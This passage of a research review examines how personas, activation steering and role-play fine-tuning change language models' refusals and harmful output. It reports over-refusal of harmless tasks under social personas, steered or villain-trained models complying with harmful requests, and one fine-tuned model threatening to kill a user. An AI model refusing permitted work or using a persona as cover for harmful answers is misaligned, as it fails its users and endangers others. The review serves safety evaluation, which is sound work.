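Switching methods lowered the average persona's harmful output rate from 17.3% to 5.9% on Llama and from 31.6% to 2.8% on Gemma. It hardly lowered the rates on the Qwen models, at 22.5% and 23.0%. The ranking of personas changed little on Llama, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two methods.

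The concentration of the excess changed mainly on Gemma. Measured against each model's few-shot baseline, the worst five personas account for 52% of the excess on Llama, 38% on Qwen3.5-9B and 36% on Qwen3.5-27B, close to the figures for system prompts. On Gemma they account for 77%, and 13 of the 24 personas fall below the baseline. Of the prompted results, this comes closest to a few personas causing most of the increase, but Gemma's summed excess is only 49 points, a tenth of what it was under system prompts, and its worst persona reaches only 9.9%.

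Models with a lower average excess may also have a higher concentration. Llama has both the lowest average excess and the highest concentration under system prompts, and Gemma has both with examples. If a model refuses so reliably that most personas make no difference, the few that still raise its harmful output rate will account for most of the excess. Four models are too few to establish this pattern, but if it holds, a high concentration share can be a sign of a safer model.

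Llama's rate of harmful responses was 2.8% when neutral sample exchanges replaced the persona's, slightly below its normal baseline of 3.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that a few harmless exchanges reinforce the model's usual caution. However, they ran this control once for each of the 25 persona slots, and the rate was 9.1% for the low-conscientiousness slot but 0.6% for the high-agreeableness slot. If every slot contained the same neutral text, the rates should have been about equal. Li and colleagues take the difference to mean that even neutral examples carry hints of personality. Alternatively, some of the persona's text may still have been in the prompt.

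### Steering toward the same traits

Activation steering gave very different results. To build a vector for a trait, Li and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of sentences, one showing the trait and the other its opposite, and ran both through the model. They averaged the differences between the activations and scaled the average to a length of one. Adding this vector at eight layers while the model writes should push the model toward the trait, and subtracting it should push the model toward the opposite. For a persona with several traits, they applied several vectors at once.

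| Persona | Llama, prompted | Llama, steered | Gemma, prompted | Gemma, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 3.7% | 81.8% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41.4% | 29.5% | 42.0% | 9.5% |
| High neuroticism | 31.3% | 8.7% | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Psychopathy | 27.6% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 10.5% |
| Mean of 24 | 17.3% | 61.8% | 31.6% | 10.8% |

On Llama, the conscientious, agreeable persona is one of the safest when prompted but the most harmful when steered. Asked for ways to plagiarize without getting caught, the prompted version refused, while the steered version wrote that "plagiarism is a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and listed strategies. The reversal appeared in all eight domains, and on violence the steered persona's harmful output rate was 100%.

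Llama's steered results are also the least concentrated in the study. The worst five personas supply only about 27% of the excess, compared with an equal share of about 21%, because the harmful output rate is above 40% for 22 of the 24 personality vectors.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The refusal direction is the average difference between a network's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and pushing activations along it makes refusals more likely. On Llama, the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors point partly away from that direction, and only the neuroticism vector points toward it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), a separate audit of six models, likewise found that a vector's effect on safety depends more on its overlap with the refusal direction than on what the trait means.

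This explains the ranking of Llama's steered personas better than it explains how high their harmful output rates are. For four of the five traits, the pole that points away from refusal is the more harmful one. But low conscientiousness and low agreeableness both point toward refusal and still reach 29.5% and 45.3%, compared with about 3% for Llama without steering. Something besides the refusal direction must be raising the rate. Perhaps any steering vector of this size disrupts the model's training to refuse. Steering with a random vector of the same length would help test this.

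The strength of the vectors matters less to the reversal. Li and colleagues tried five strengths with five personas on Llama, and the conscientious, agreeable persona was more harmful than the careless one at every strength. They also had another model rate how strongly each persona came through in answers to everyday questions. The ratings at the strength used in the main test were closest to those for the system prompts. The reversal is therefore unlikely to come from setting the strength too high.

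Gemma's flat results are harder to interpret. Its steered personas all fall between 9.5% and 11.7%, and its rate under the neutral prompt is 10.7%, so steering seems to have had no effect. Li and colleagues treat this as a difference in vulnerability, but they used vectors of the same length on all four models and matched the strength to the system prompts only on Llama. If Gemma's activations are larger, the same vector would change them proportionally less, and the personality may never have appeared. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality steering on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the vector for self-interest hardly changed the model's personality and raised the harmful output rate by only 0.6 points.

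The Qwen3.5-27B results raise the same doubt, since the model's average steered rate of 3.5% is slightly below its neutral rate. Steering did affect Qwen3.5-9B, which averaged 9.4%. Its "competitive achiever," an ambitious and disciplined persona, reached 44.5% when steered, compared with 10.0% when prompted. The steered result looks more like an outlier than any other in the study. That persona alone accounts for about a quarter of the excess over the neutral prompt, and the worst five account for about 65%.

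The paper is inconsistent about whether the steered rankings transfer between models. According to the main text, vulnerability to steering depends on the architecture, but a table of statistical tests gives a rank correlation of 0.70 between Llama's and Gemma's steered personas. Recalculating it from the published rates gives about 0.24. Even that figure is nearly meaningless, because Gemma's highest and lowest personas differ by only about two points.

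### Models that reason before they answer

Li and colleagues also tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. With ten of the personas in the system prompt, including the neutral one, their harmful output rates were 21.5% and 23.3%. The reasoning step didn't reliably prevent harmful output, though it might be expected to help a model recognize that a careless character doesn't change what is dangerous.

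Those look better than the averages for Gemma and the Qwen3.5 models, but part of the difference is the panel. For the same ten personas, the four other models average between 22% and 32%. The reasoning models are therefore at the safe end of the range and about level with Llama, which is a quarter of their size and doesn't reason. (They also answered fewer requests, 20 per domain, so small differences mean little.)

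Steering affected the two models differently when Li and colleagues used vectors four times as strong as in the main test. QwQ's rate of harmful output stayed near its neutral level of 9.4% whatever the persona. The DeepSeek model's rate reached 60% with the conscientious, agreeable persona but averaged about 17% with the other eight, well below its neutral level of 28.8%. At the normal strength, on half of the domains, the conscientious, agreeable persona was still more harmful than the careless one, at 51% compared with 34%, so Llama's strangest result also appeared on another model.

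### Judges, prompts and mismatched profiles

Nearly all of these rates depend on one classifier, Llama Guard 3. Li and colleagues compared it with two other automated judges on 1,500 responses and report that it agreed with the majority of the three 90.5% of the time. That figure overstates its agreement with the other judges, because its own verdict counted toward the majority. Corrected for chance, its agreement with the other two was 0.61 and 0.72. This is high enough to trust a difference between 4% and 40%, but not to rank personas three percentage points apart.

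Steering also makes judging harder. Strong steering sometimes produced rambling text dominated by the character's personality, which Llama Guard often labelled unsafe because it contained fragments of harmful content. Some of the steered answers counted as harmful would therefore be of no use to anyone. The plagiarism answer was coherent, though, and Li and colleagues found that other answers from that persona were also coherent at the normal steering strength.

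At least one of the published personality profiles appears to be wrong. "Calm manipulator" and "psychopathy" have different profiles, so they should have received different vectors, but their steered rates are identical to three decimal places on all four models. This suggests that they received the same vector.

"Calm authority" is odd in another way. It combines high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism, and its prompted rate on Gemma is 47.8%. The persona with only the first two traits has a rate of 12.3%, and the one with only low neuroticism has a rate of 14.5%. The traits may interact, or the prompt may not have matched the profile. A mismatch would undermine any claim about which trait causes the high rate, but it wouldn't affect the concentration shares, which don't depend on the profiles.

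Wording matters even when the profile is the same. Narcissism and Machiavellianism have identical Big Five profiles in the study, and their prompts differ mainly in the label. Yet narcissism is 12 points worse on Llama, and Machiavellianism is 11 points worse on Gemma. Zhou and colleagues found something similar with harmless questions. When they reworded the prompt, persona effects measured under the old wording became less useful for predicting the new ones.

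Finally, all the personas are extreme, with traits pushed to one end of a scale. Each request was also a single message with no earlier conversation, except in the few-shot test, whereas a user may talk to a company's chatbot for an hour.

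## Whether newer models and longer conversations weaken persona effects

Developers retrain their models every few months, and some of that training changes what the models refuse, so a persona effect measured on one version may be smaller on the next. The effect may also shrink over a long conversation, as more text accumulates after the persona description. Researchers have tested both ideas, though mostly with measures other than the harmful output rate.

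### Refusals of harmless tasks, version by version

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, across 16 open-weight models from several generations of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or whether it is offensive. The 15 personas were bare social descriptions such as "a Black person" or "a woman." Prompts asked how such a person would label the text, so the model was predicting someone's answer more than playing a character.

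Fifteen personas and nine phrasings make 135 versions of every text, too many to run on 16 models, so Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues drew ten random combinations per text. For the sentence-logic task, this cut the number of prompts per model from 405,000 to 30,000. Random draws give every persona about the same mix of texts and phrasings, so the personas' average refusal rates are comparable even though no two were tested on exactly the same prompts. On the offensiveness task, each persona got about 3,100 prompts per model, enough to measure a 10% refusal rate to within about one percentage point.

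The offensiveness task drew the most false refusals:

| Model | False refusals with personas | Increase over prompts without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 87.36% | 12.38 points |
| Llama3-8B | 23.45% | 14.08 points |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.12% | at most 6.12 points |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.10% | at most 0.10 points |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.27% | 17.27 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0 points |
| Gemma-7B | 0.19% | at most 0.19 points |
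| Gemma2-9B | 13.18% | 13.15 points |

(An increase can't be larger than the rate itself, which is where the "at most" figures come from.)

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the false refusal rate fell by 64 points, but the part due to personas grew slightly. Without a persona, Llama2-13B refused 75% of these harmless prompts and Llama3-8B refused 9%. Personas more than doubled Llama3-8B's rate. The persona effect did not shrink until Llama 3.1 and 3.2, when few refusals remained. Qwen fell to zero. Gemma went the other way, and nearly all of Gemma2-9B's false refusals appeared only when the prompt mentioned a persona.

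To weigh personas against the other ingredients of a prompt, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up one contribution from each:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_{\text{persona}}+b_{\text{task}}+b_{\text{phrasing}}+b_{\text{model}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a refusal, and each $b$ is measured against a reference case. The Black persona (coefficient 2.62) multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 14 compared with the atheist persona. Moving from the logic task to the offensiveness task multiplies the odds by 64, and moving from Llama2-13B to Llama3-8B divides them by 36. In a second analysis, the choice of model ranks first, followed by task, persona and phrasing. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable, and suggest that earlier work overestimated their effects.

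The regression can't support the first half of that conclusion, because it gives each persona a single coefficient for all 16 models and so assumes that its effect on the odds of refusal is the same in each. A constant effect on the odds would still look like a shrinking effect on refusal rates if newer models refused less often without a persona. Multiplying the odds by 14 raises a refusal rate of 50% to 93%, but raises a rate of 0.1% only to 1.4%. Personas may have smaller effects on refusal rates in newer Llama and Qwen models just because those models refuse less to begin with.

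The ranking also depends on which models and phrasings were tested. Llama 2 refuses so much more than any other model that including it makes the choice of model look decisive. Phrasing matters more than its last place suggests. On Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B, about 99% of the false refusals came from the three phrasings that let the model answer freely, and telling the model to reply with only the label nearly eliminated them.

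The bigger limit is that this evidence concerns false refusals, not harmful output. These personas made models more cautious, while those in the earlier sections made them less cautious. A model that stops refusing harmless tasks may have become better at recognizing them, or it may refuse fewer requests of all kinds, including those it should refuse.

### Other differences between versions

Results from an older comparison are also mixed. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested 162 personas on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4. It also tested 30 versions of "a helpful assistant" to measure how much variation comes from wording alone, and results varied more across the real personas on every test. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst persona, averaged over three sets of factual and social questions, was 20.8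 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 4.6 on GPT-4.

GPT-4's refusals still varied widely by persona. On questionnaires about social attitudes, it refused 23% of the time as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg and 98% of the time as the Austrian far-right politician Jörg Haider. Its stated reason, that it can't answer as a real person, would apply equally to both. So a model can become steadier in one respect while still refusing far more often with some personas than with others.

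Even without personas, harmful output doesn't fall steadily from one model version to the next. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), the share of attack prompts that drew harmful answers rose to 33.7% for Gemma 3 before falling to 12.3% for Gemma 4.

The Qwen family shows the risk of reading too much into false refusals. Qwen2.5 had almost none with any persona, yet its successor, Qwen3.5, had the largest average excess rates in *Persona Non Grata*. The personas and requests were different, so this doesn't show that Qwen got worse, but the near-zero false refusal rate clearly didn't mean that personas had stopped affecting Qwen models. Settling whether newer models are less affected by personas would require testing successive versions of one family with the same personas and harmful requests, which none of these studies does.

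### Do models play villains too badly to be dangerous?

Safety training could also affect the most harmful personas most strongly. That would lower the highest rates of harmful output in a panel and spread the remaining excess more evenly across personas.

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models play characters of different morality. It used 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, from paragons like Jean Valjean to villains like Joffrey Baratheon. Each model continued a scene in character, and a judge model deducted points for every lapse. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so models already have trouble playing selfish characters, not just outright malicious ones.

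Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and point to Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on flawed but good characters, at 3.37, but dropped more than average on villains, where it scored 2.56 and ranked tenth of 18 entries. However, the bottom two places went to Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, which Yi and colleagues don't single out as heavily safety-trained. Their explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because they didn't compare any model before and after safety training.

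A model that plays a villain badly can still produce harmful output. Claude Opus 4.1, asked to play two ancient schemers trying to outwit each other, wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, and lost points because the characters should have been subtle. A toxicity classifier might well have rated the clumsy version more toxic than a faithful one. The scenes also contained no harmful requests, so a model that plays an unconvincing psychopath in them may still explain how to write malware when asked. In *Persona Non Grata*, psychopathy was the most harmful prompted persona on two of the four models.

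Tests in which a model rejects the role altogether give better evidence that persona effects can be weakened. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told three models to behave in a deliberately unethical and psychologically harmful way, 100 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the persona every time. DeepSeek-V3 gave no answers because the service returned a block or an error each time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the persona in all 100 trials.

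For the first two systems, this persona's excess would be about zero. But it was explicitly harmful, which makes it easy to catch. The most harmful prompted persona on Llama-3.1-8B was merely careless and disorganized, so a safeguard that looks for wicked characters would be unlikely to stop it. Models often accept even notorious names. Among the political figures that Luz de Araujo and Roth tested, Adolf Hitler drew the most refusals, but the average across models was only 12%.

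### A shift that any persona might cause

If safety training lowers the highest harmful output rates among personas, something else may raise the lowest ones. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated a classic psychology experiment on favoritism using gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to divide points between members of two meaningless groups, and it sometimes refused this harmless task.

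In the condition that named the experiment and used its original groups, the model refused 23.8% of the time with no persona, 2.5% with a persona described as warm and cooperative, and 1.9% with a skeptical, independent-minded one. Averaged over all four conditions, it refused about 17% of the time with no persona, 2% with the warm persona and 3% with the skeptical one. With 160 responses per persona in each condition, the differences between no persona and either persona are too large to be explained by chance.

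Two opposite personalities had nearly the same effect, so personality is probably not the cause. Perhaps having any character makes the model less likely to refuse. The 2023 ChatGPT test provides some support for this, since even the persona "a normal person" made the model much more likely to respond, although "a good person" had little effect.

A shared shift like this would make the excess look less concentrated. Among the five invented personas from the first section, the warlord accounted for 74% of the summed excess. If merely having a persona added ten points to every rate, the warlord's share would drop to 47%. A study that uses an empty prompt as its baseline will include the shift in every excess rate, while one that uses a neutral persona, as *Persona Non Grata* does, will mostly subtract it out.

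The evidence for a common shift is thin, though, because it comes from two one-sentence personas tested on one model, using a task with nothing dangerous in it. Bose suggests testing a bare name with no traits, which would separate the effect of having an identity from the effect of these two descriptions. Personas also don't always shift behavior in the same direction, and they increased refusals in the tests by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues. Asking a model what a Black person would find offensive raises concerns about stereotyping that telling it "you are warm and cooperative" doesn't.

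Bose almost missed the result because the software searched for straight apostrophes and classified the model's refusals, which used curly ones, as formatting errors. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also detected refusals by matching opening phrases. A newer model that refuses in different words would look more willing to comply than it is, which could account for part of any apparent decline between versions.

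### Closed models of 2026

Most of these results come from open-weight models or from closed models that their makers have since replaced. Searches of the preprint server arXiv turn up no study that measures harmful output rates under assigned personas on a closed model released in 2026. Companies may have run such tests and reported them in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models.

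The nearest published work, Wu and Shi's *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), studied how models judge people's motives and did not try to elicit harmful output. Wu and Shi gave Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 personas matched to a human sample, then had them rate the motives of a doctor who learns that a colleague is committing insurance fraud. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four models attributed less malice to him than human respondents did. Because the personas were ordinary and the results were averaged over them, this is at most weak evidence that a charitable default survives a persona.

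### Over a hundred rounds of conversation

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to personas in long conversations. The models were small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each system prompt described one of eight characters and told the model never to step out of the role. The characters included the vampire Lestat, the murderous computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the hapless boss from *The Office*.

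Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated a few long dialogues per character, because running a new hundred-round conversation for every test question would have been impractical. They cut each dialogue off at ten evenly spaced points, from no conversation to the full length of over 100 rounds, and added each test question at every cutoff point. In half of the dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user asked for everyday help, such as recipes and travel plans. The safety questions came from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

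At the start of a conversation, models with personas complied with more unsafe questions than the same models without personas, and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the unsafe questions, until their refusal rates matched or passed those of the models without personas. The increase was already statistically significant at the first checkpoint, about eleven rounds in. For example, Gemma-3-27B playing Lestat answered a question about how to kill someone painfully when it was asked at the start, but refused it after 102 rounds of interview.

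Luz de Araujo and colleagues give refusal rates only in graphs, but their regressions indicate how much the persona effect depends on model size. They sorted the models into three levels: the smaller model of each family, the larger one, and Gemini. Each step up narrowed the average gap between persona and baseline on unsafe questions by about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 8) and reduced the change between the first and last round by about 9 points. The smaller models therefore started with a larger persona effect and lost more of it, though the gap was significant even for Gemini.

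The starting gap may be somewhat inflated because some in-character answers counted as compliance even though they contained nothing harmful. The judge model recorded only whether a response contained an explicit refusal, and it agreed with a human on 98% of a sample of 50. Gemma-3-4B, playing Michael Scott, was asked how to "snipe" a local politician and rambled about exposing the politician's lack of connection with the people, which counted as compliance.

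Luz de Araujo and colleagues explain the trend as a return to the model's default behavior. This fits their other measurements. The characters' style, knowledge and personality all faded, and the number of word patterns that distinguished persona answers from baseline answers fell by 41%. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes a common explanation for this fading, which is that the system prompt loses influence as more text follows it.

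Forgetting the character can't fully explain the rise in refusals, however. The characters faded faster when users asked for everyday help than when they interviewed the character. If fading alone restored safety, refusals of unsafe questions should have risen most in the everyday dialogues, but they ended up higher in the interviews. Refusals of harmless questions also rose in the interviews. The harmless conversation may make the model more careful. A hundred rounds about hobbies and shortbread may have the same effect as the innocent sample exchanges in *Persona Non Grata*. Those exchanges made Gemma far safer than a system prompt did.

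Long conversations weaken persona effects in some models much more than in others. Besides the openly harmful persona, Reani and colleagues ran a sarcastic one through 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each, on subjects such as medicine and finance. A judge model rated how harmful each reply seemed on a seven-point scale. In the first third of the conversation, sarcasm raised the score by about 1.9 points on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini and by 2.8 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over the full 100 turns, the persona's score fell by 1.9 points on the first two models but by only 0.2 on Gemini, where the initial effect was strongest. Because the replies were to ordinary questions, these ratings measure nastiness more than danger.

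If every character ended up near the baseline late in a conversation, the differences between characters would shrink too, and single-message tests like *Persona Non Grata* would overstate how much characters differ at that point. But the main results in *Persistent Personas?* are averages over eight characters, and an average can reach the baseline while one character stays well above it and another drops below.

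A model's baseline behavior, without a persona, may also change over a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), where the user keeps pushing for unsafe answers, the share of safe responses fell from nearly all to about 45% by the eleventh turn. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) documents models drifting from their default character even without hostile users, in conversations about therapy and philosophy. If a persona fades during a conversation about cooking, the user is left with an ordinary, fairly cautious assistant. But if the conversation has already made the model less cautious, losing the persona may not make its answers any safer.

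## Models fine-tuned to play one character

A character described in a system prompt may fade as the conversation grows. Role-play fine-tuning instead trains the character into the model's weights. A developer takes a model that already refuses harmful requests and trains it further on one character's dialogue, producing a separate model for each character. The character might last longer because it doesn't depend on a system prompt, but the two main studies of these models' safety did not test long conversations.

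Fine-tuning also makes a model resemble its character more closely than prompting does. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, scored how much Llama-3-8B's answers overlapped with reference answers for 95 characters. The average score was 19.6 with no persona, 21.5 with the character's profile in the system prompt, and 27.3 after fine-tuning. The prompt raised the score about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did.

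### Ninety-five versions of one model

The characters come from RoleBench, a dataset of in-character answers to general instructions and to questions about the characters. Zhao and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B per character and gave each version the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. GPT-4o judged whether each response explicitly rejected the request. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. If all responses without an explicit refusal counted as harmful, the harmful output rate would have risen from 1.5% to about 25%.

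The paper's title refers to Po, the good-natured hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. The fine-tuned model used his playful tone to justify harmful actions. Good-natured characters can therefore produce harmful output too, though villains have the highest published rates.

Most of the other results cover only ten of the 95 characters. Zhao and colleagues chose these ten by sorting the full set into positive, negative and hard-to-classify personalities, then randomly picking four, four and two from those groups.

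| Llama-3-8B | Characters covered | Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | AdvBench | 98.46% |
| Mean after fine-tuning | All 95 | AdvBench | 74.78% |
| Mean after fine-tuning | Ten-role subset | AdvBench | 76.40% |
| Before fine-tuning | – | BeaverTails | 91.40% |
| Mean after fine-tuning | Ten-role subset | BeaverTails | 69.31% |
| Queen Catherine | One of the ten | Not named | 94.00% |
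| Stephen Hawking | One of the ten | Not named | 88.90% |
| Gaston (*Beauty and the Beast*) | One of the ten | Not named | 44.70% |
| Freddy Krueger (*A Nightmare on Elm Street*) | One of the ten | Not named | 23.50% |

The rates for single characters can't come from AdvBench, because 23.50% of its 520 requests would be 122.2 refusals, which isn't a whole number. They most likely come from BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, since the rates for individual models on it also come in steps of 0.1 points. If so, Queen Catherine refused slightly more often than the original model, and Hawking only slightly less often.

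On BeaverTails, the ten characters' refusal rates fell by a total of about 220 points. Freddy Krueger accounts for 68 of those points and Gaston for 47, so together they account for roughly half of the increase in non-refusals. That is slightly more concentrated than in *Persona Non Grata*, where the worst five of 24 prompted personas accounted for between 35% and 48% of the excess.

The estimate assumes the single-character rates come from full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights. Zhao and colleagues also used LoRA, which takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. LoRA lowered refusals less on average, so if the single-character rates come from LoRA, the two villains' share would be about 90%.

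### Other models, other training methods

The average fall also depends on the model and the training method. These are the AdvBench refusal rates for the ten-role subset:

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.46% | 76.40% | 87.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.04% | 88.19% | 89.90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.42% | 93.12% | 85.04% |

Llama lost the most under full fine-tuning and Gemma the least, but under LoRA Gemma lost the most. The headline fall of 24 points comes from the worst-affected model, so it should not be treated as typical of role-play fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well these results apply to the much larger models that many companies use.

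### Is it the character or the training?

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data doesn't involve a character. According to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), models often refuse far fewer harmful requests after training on data from a specialized domain. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same problem after training on harmless customer data.

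Zhao and colleagues used the original model as their baseline. A model fine-tuned on the same amount of neutral text would be a better one, because some of the average fall may have nothing to do with role-play. The choice of baseline matters less for the differences between characters because every character's model went through the same kind of training.

But chance in the training could explain some of those differences. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup had surprisingly large effects on safety results. With one reported rate per character, the five-point gap between Hawking and Queen Catherine could easily be noise, though the 70-point gap between Queen Catherine and Freddy Krueger is much harder to explain by chance.

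### What counts as a refusal

As in other studies that count refusals, not all the responses that GPT-4o classed as non-refusals were harmful. When a user asked what would happen if they gave their mother bleach to drink, the fine-tuned Gaston laughed and boasted that no one drinks like Gaston. That is a terrible answer, but it gives no instructions. The original Llama-3 warned that bleach can kill and advised calling emergency services. This is probably the best possible answer, but it doesn't explicitly reject the question either.

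The measure may exaggerate the gap between villains and other characters, because a blustering villain often neither refuses nor provides anything useful.

Refusal rates can also obscure how harmful a model's answers are. After Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, the model still refused often, but some of its answers were vicious. In one, it threatened to kill the user for voting. Two characters with the same refusal rate could differ greatly in the harm they do when they answer.

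### Changing the share of villains

Among the single-character models, those playing villains tend to refuse less, but the characters also differ in vocabulary, subject matter and much else. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead varied the amount of villain dialogue in the training data. They labelled 21 of the same 95 characters as villains and trained six versions of Llama-3-8B, each on a mixture of many characters.

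Every version had 25,458 training samples. The villains' share rose from 0% to 50% (12,729 samples) in steps of ten percentage points, with each villain sample replacing one from another character. The version without villains had also gone through role-play fine-tuning, so it provides the control that the single-character study lacks.

Tang and colleagues measured safety with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, and focused on its questions about offensiveness and bias. Both scores fell consistently as the villains' share rose. They report only one model for each share, but the trend is probably real, because training noise alone would put six scores in descending order only once in 720 tries.

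The effect looks small, though. All the offensiveness scores lie between about 0.68 and 0.72, and all the bias scores between 0.34 and 0.40, so replacing half the training data with villain dialogue lowered the offensiveness score by at most about 0.04 and the bias score by at most about 0.06. The scores are normalized, and Tang and colleagues publish them only as a chart, so the change in the number of correct answers is unclear.

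This result is consistent with the large falls in refusals for Freddy Krueger and Gaston, because a model can recognize an offensive remark in a multiple-choice question and still make one when it plays a villain. Each model in this experiment had also learned many characters, so the scores don't measure how any one character behaves.

The small decline may still matter to companies that train one model to play many characters. SafetyBench tests a model's general safety judgment, not its behavior as a villain. If training on villain dialogue weakens that judgment, removing the villains from the characters users can choose wouldn't fully undo the damage.

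Villain data also made the models better at role-play. Scores for knowledge of the character, style and negative social behavior all rose with the share of villains in the training data. Yi and colleagues found that prompted models play villains poorly, so a developer who wants a convincing villain has a reason to fine-tune on villain data even though it lowers safety.

### Who counts as a villain

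Tang and colleagues chose villains partly for their "potential to generate biased or harmful content," which makes the experiment somewhat circular. It shows that training on dialogue from characters the researchers expected to be harmful lowers safety, but it can't separate the effect of a villain's motives from the effect of crude or prejudiced language.

The labels are fairly consistent between the studies. The only clear disagreement about Zhao and colleagues' ten characters is over the mercenary Deadpool, whom they call negative but Tang and colleagues leave off their list of villains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their classifications may be wrong.

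Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much villains contribute to the fall in refusal rate across all 95 single-character models. If all 21 villains refused only 34% of requests, the average for Freddy Krueger and Gaston, they would account for about 14 of the 24 points by which the average refusal rate fell. The other 74 characters would account for the rest, about 40% of the fall. Their share would be larger if the typical villain refuses more requests than these two, which Zhao and colleagues chose as examples of high risk.

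The ten-role subset also suggests that villains alone don't cause the decline, though ten characters are too few to settle the matter. Negative characters make up 40% of the subset, nearly double the share of villains in the full set, yet its average refusal rate on AdvBench is slightly higher (76.40% compared with 74.78%).

### Safety training that adapts to the character

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, called SaRFT, looks for the risky samples in each character's own training data. It compares how likely the original model is to produce a sample's answer under two system prompts. One describes the character, and the other adds instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. The method flags a sample with request $x$ and answer $y$ as risky if

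$$\pi_{\text{unsafe}}(y\mid x)>\pi_{\text{role}}(y\mid x),$$

meaning that the unsafe prompt makes the answer more likely than the character description does.

The model then trains on all the samples, but with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on the flagged ones:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance from the original model on the flagged samples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method uses no outside safety data, and it gives riskier characters more protection because it flags more of their samples. It flagged 41% of Gaston's samples and 40% of Freddy Krueger's, compared with 27% of Queen Catherine's and 20% of Hawking's. Zhao and colleagues set $\lambda$ separately for each character, which would add work for a company with thousands of characters.

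With full fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B, SaRFT raised the ten-role average on AdvBench from 76.40% to 92.50%, recovering about three-quarters of the drop from the original 98.46%. The role-play score hardly changed. SaRFT also raised Qwen's rate from 88.19% to 98.15% and Gemma's from 93.12% to 96.08%.

Choosing the right samples explains only part of this gain. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to randomly chosen samples, in the same proportion for each character, Llama still reached 87.25%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from keeping the model close to its original behavior on some of the data, and one-third from identifying the risky samples. They report only average refusal rates for the repaired models, so it isn't clear whether Freddy Krueger still refused far less often than Queen Catherine.

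Tang and colleagues' remedy also takes the request into account. They argue that a villain is most dangerous when the request fits the character's story, as when a user asks the Joker about bombs. They train the model to write a role-play score and a safety score before each answer. For requests closely tied to a villain's story, they generate 20 answers, keep those a separate scoring model rates as safe enough, and train the model further on them.

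On Llama-3-8B, this raised the average of the two SafetyBench scores from 0.550 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.649, and role-play improved too. On a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the safety average rose from 0.645 to 0.722, but the role-play score fell from 0.673 to 0.644.

Role-play data can make a model safer if it teaches the model when to refuse. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), fine-tuning on such data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on adversarial safety tests from 42.49 to 73.51. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a character designed to be safe into the model's weights to defend against jailbreaks.

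## Measurements inside the network

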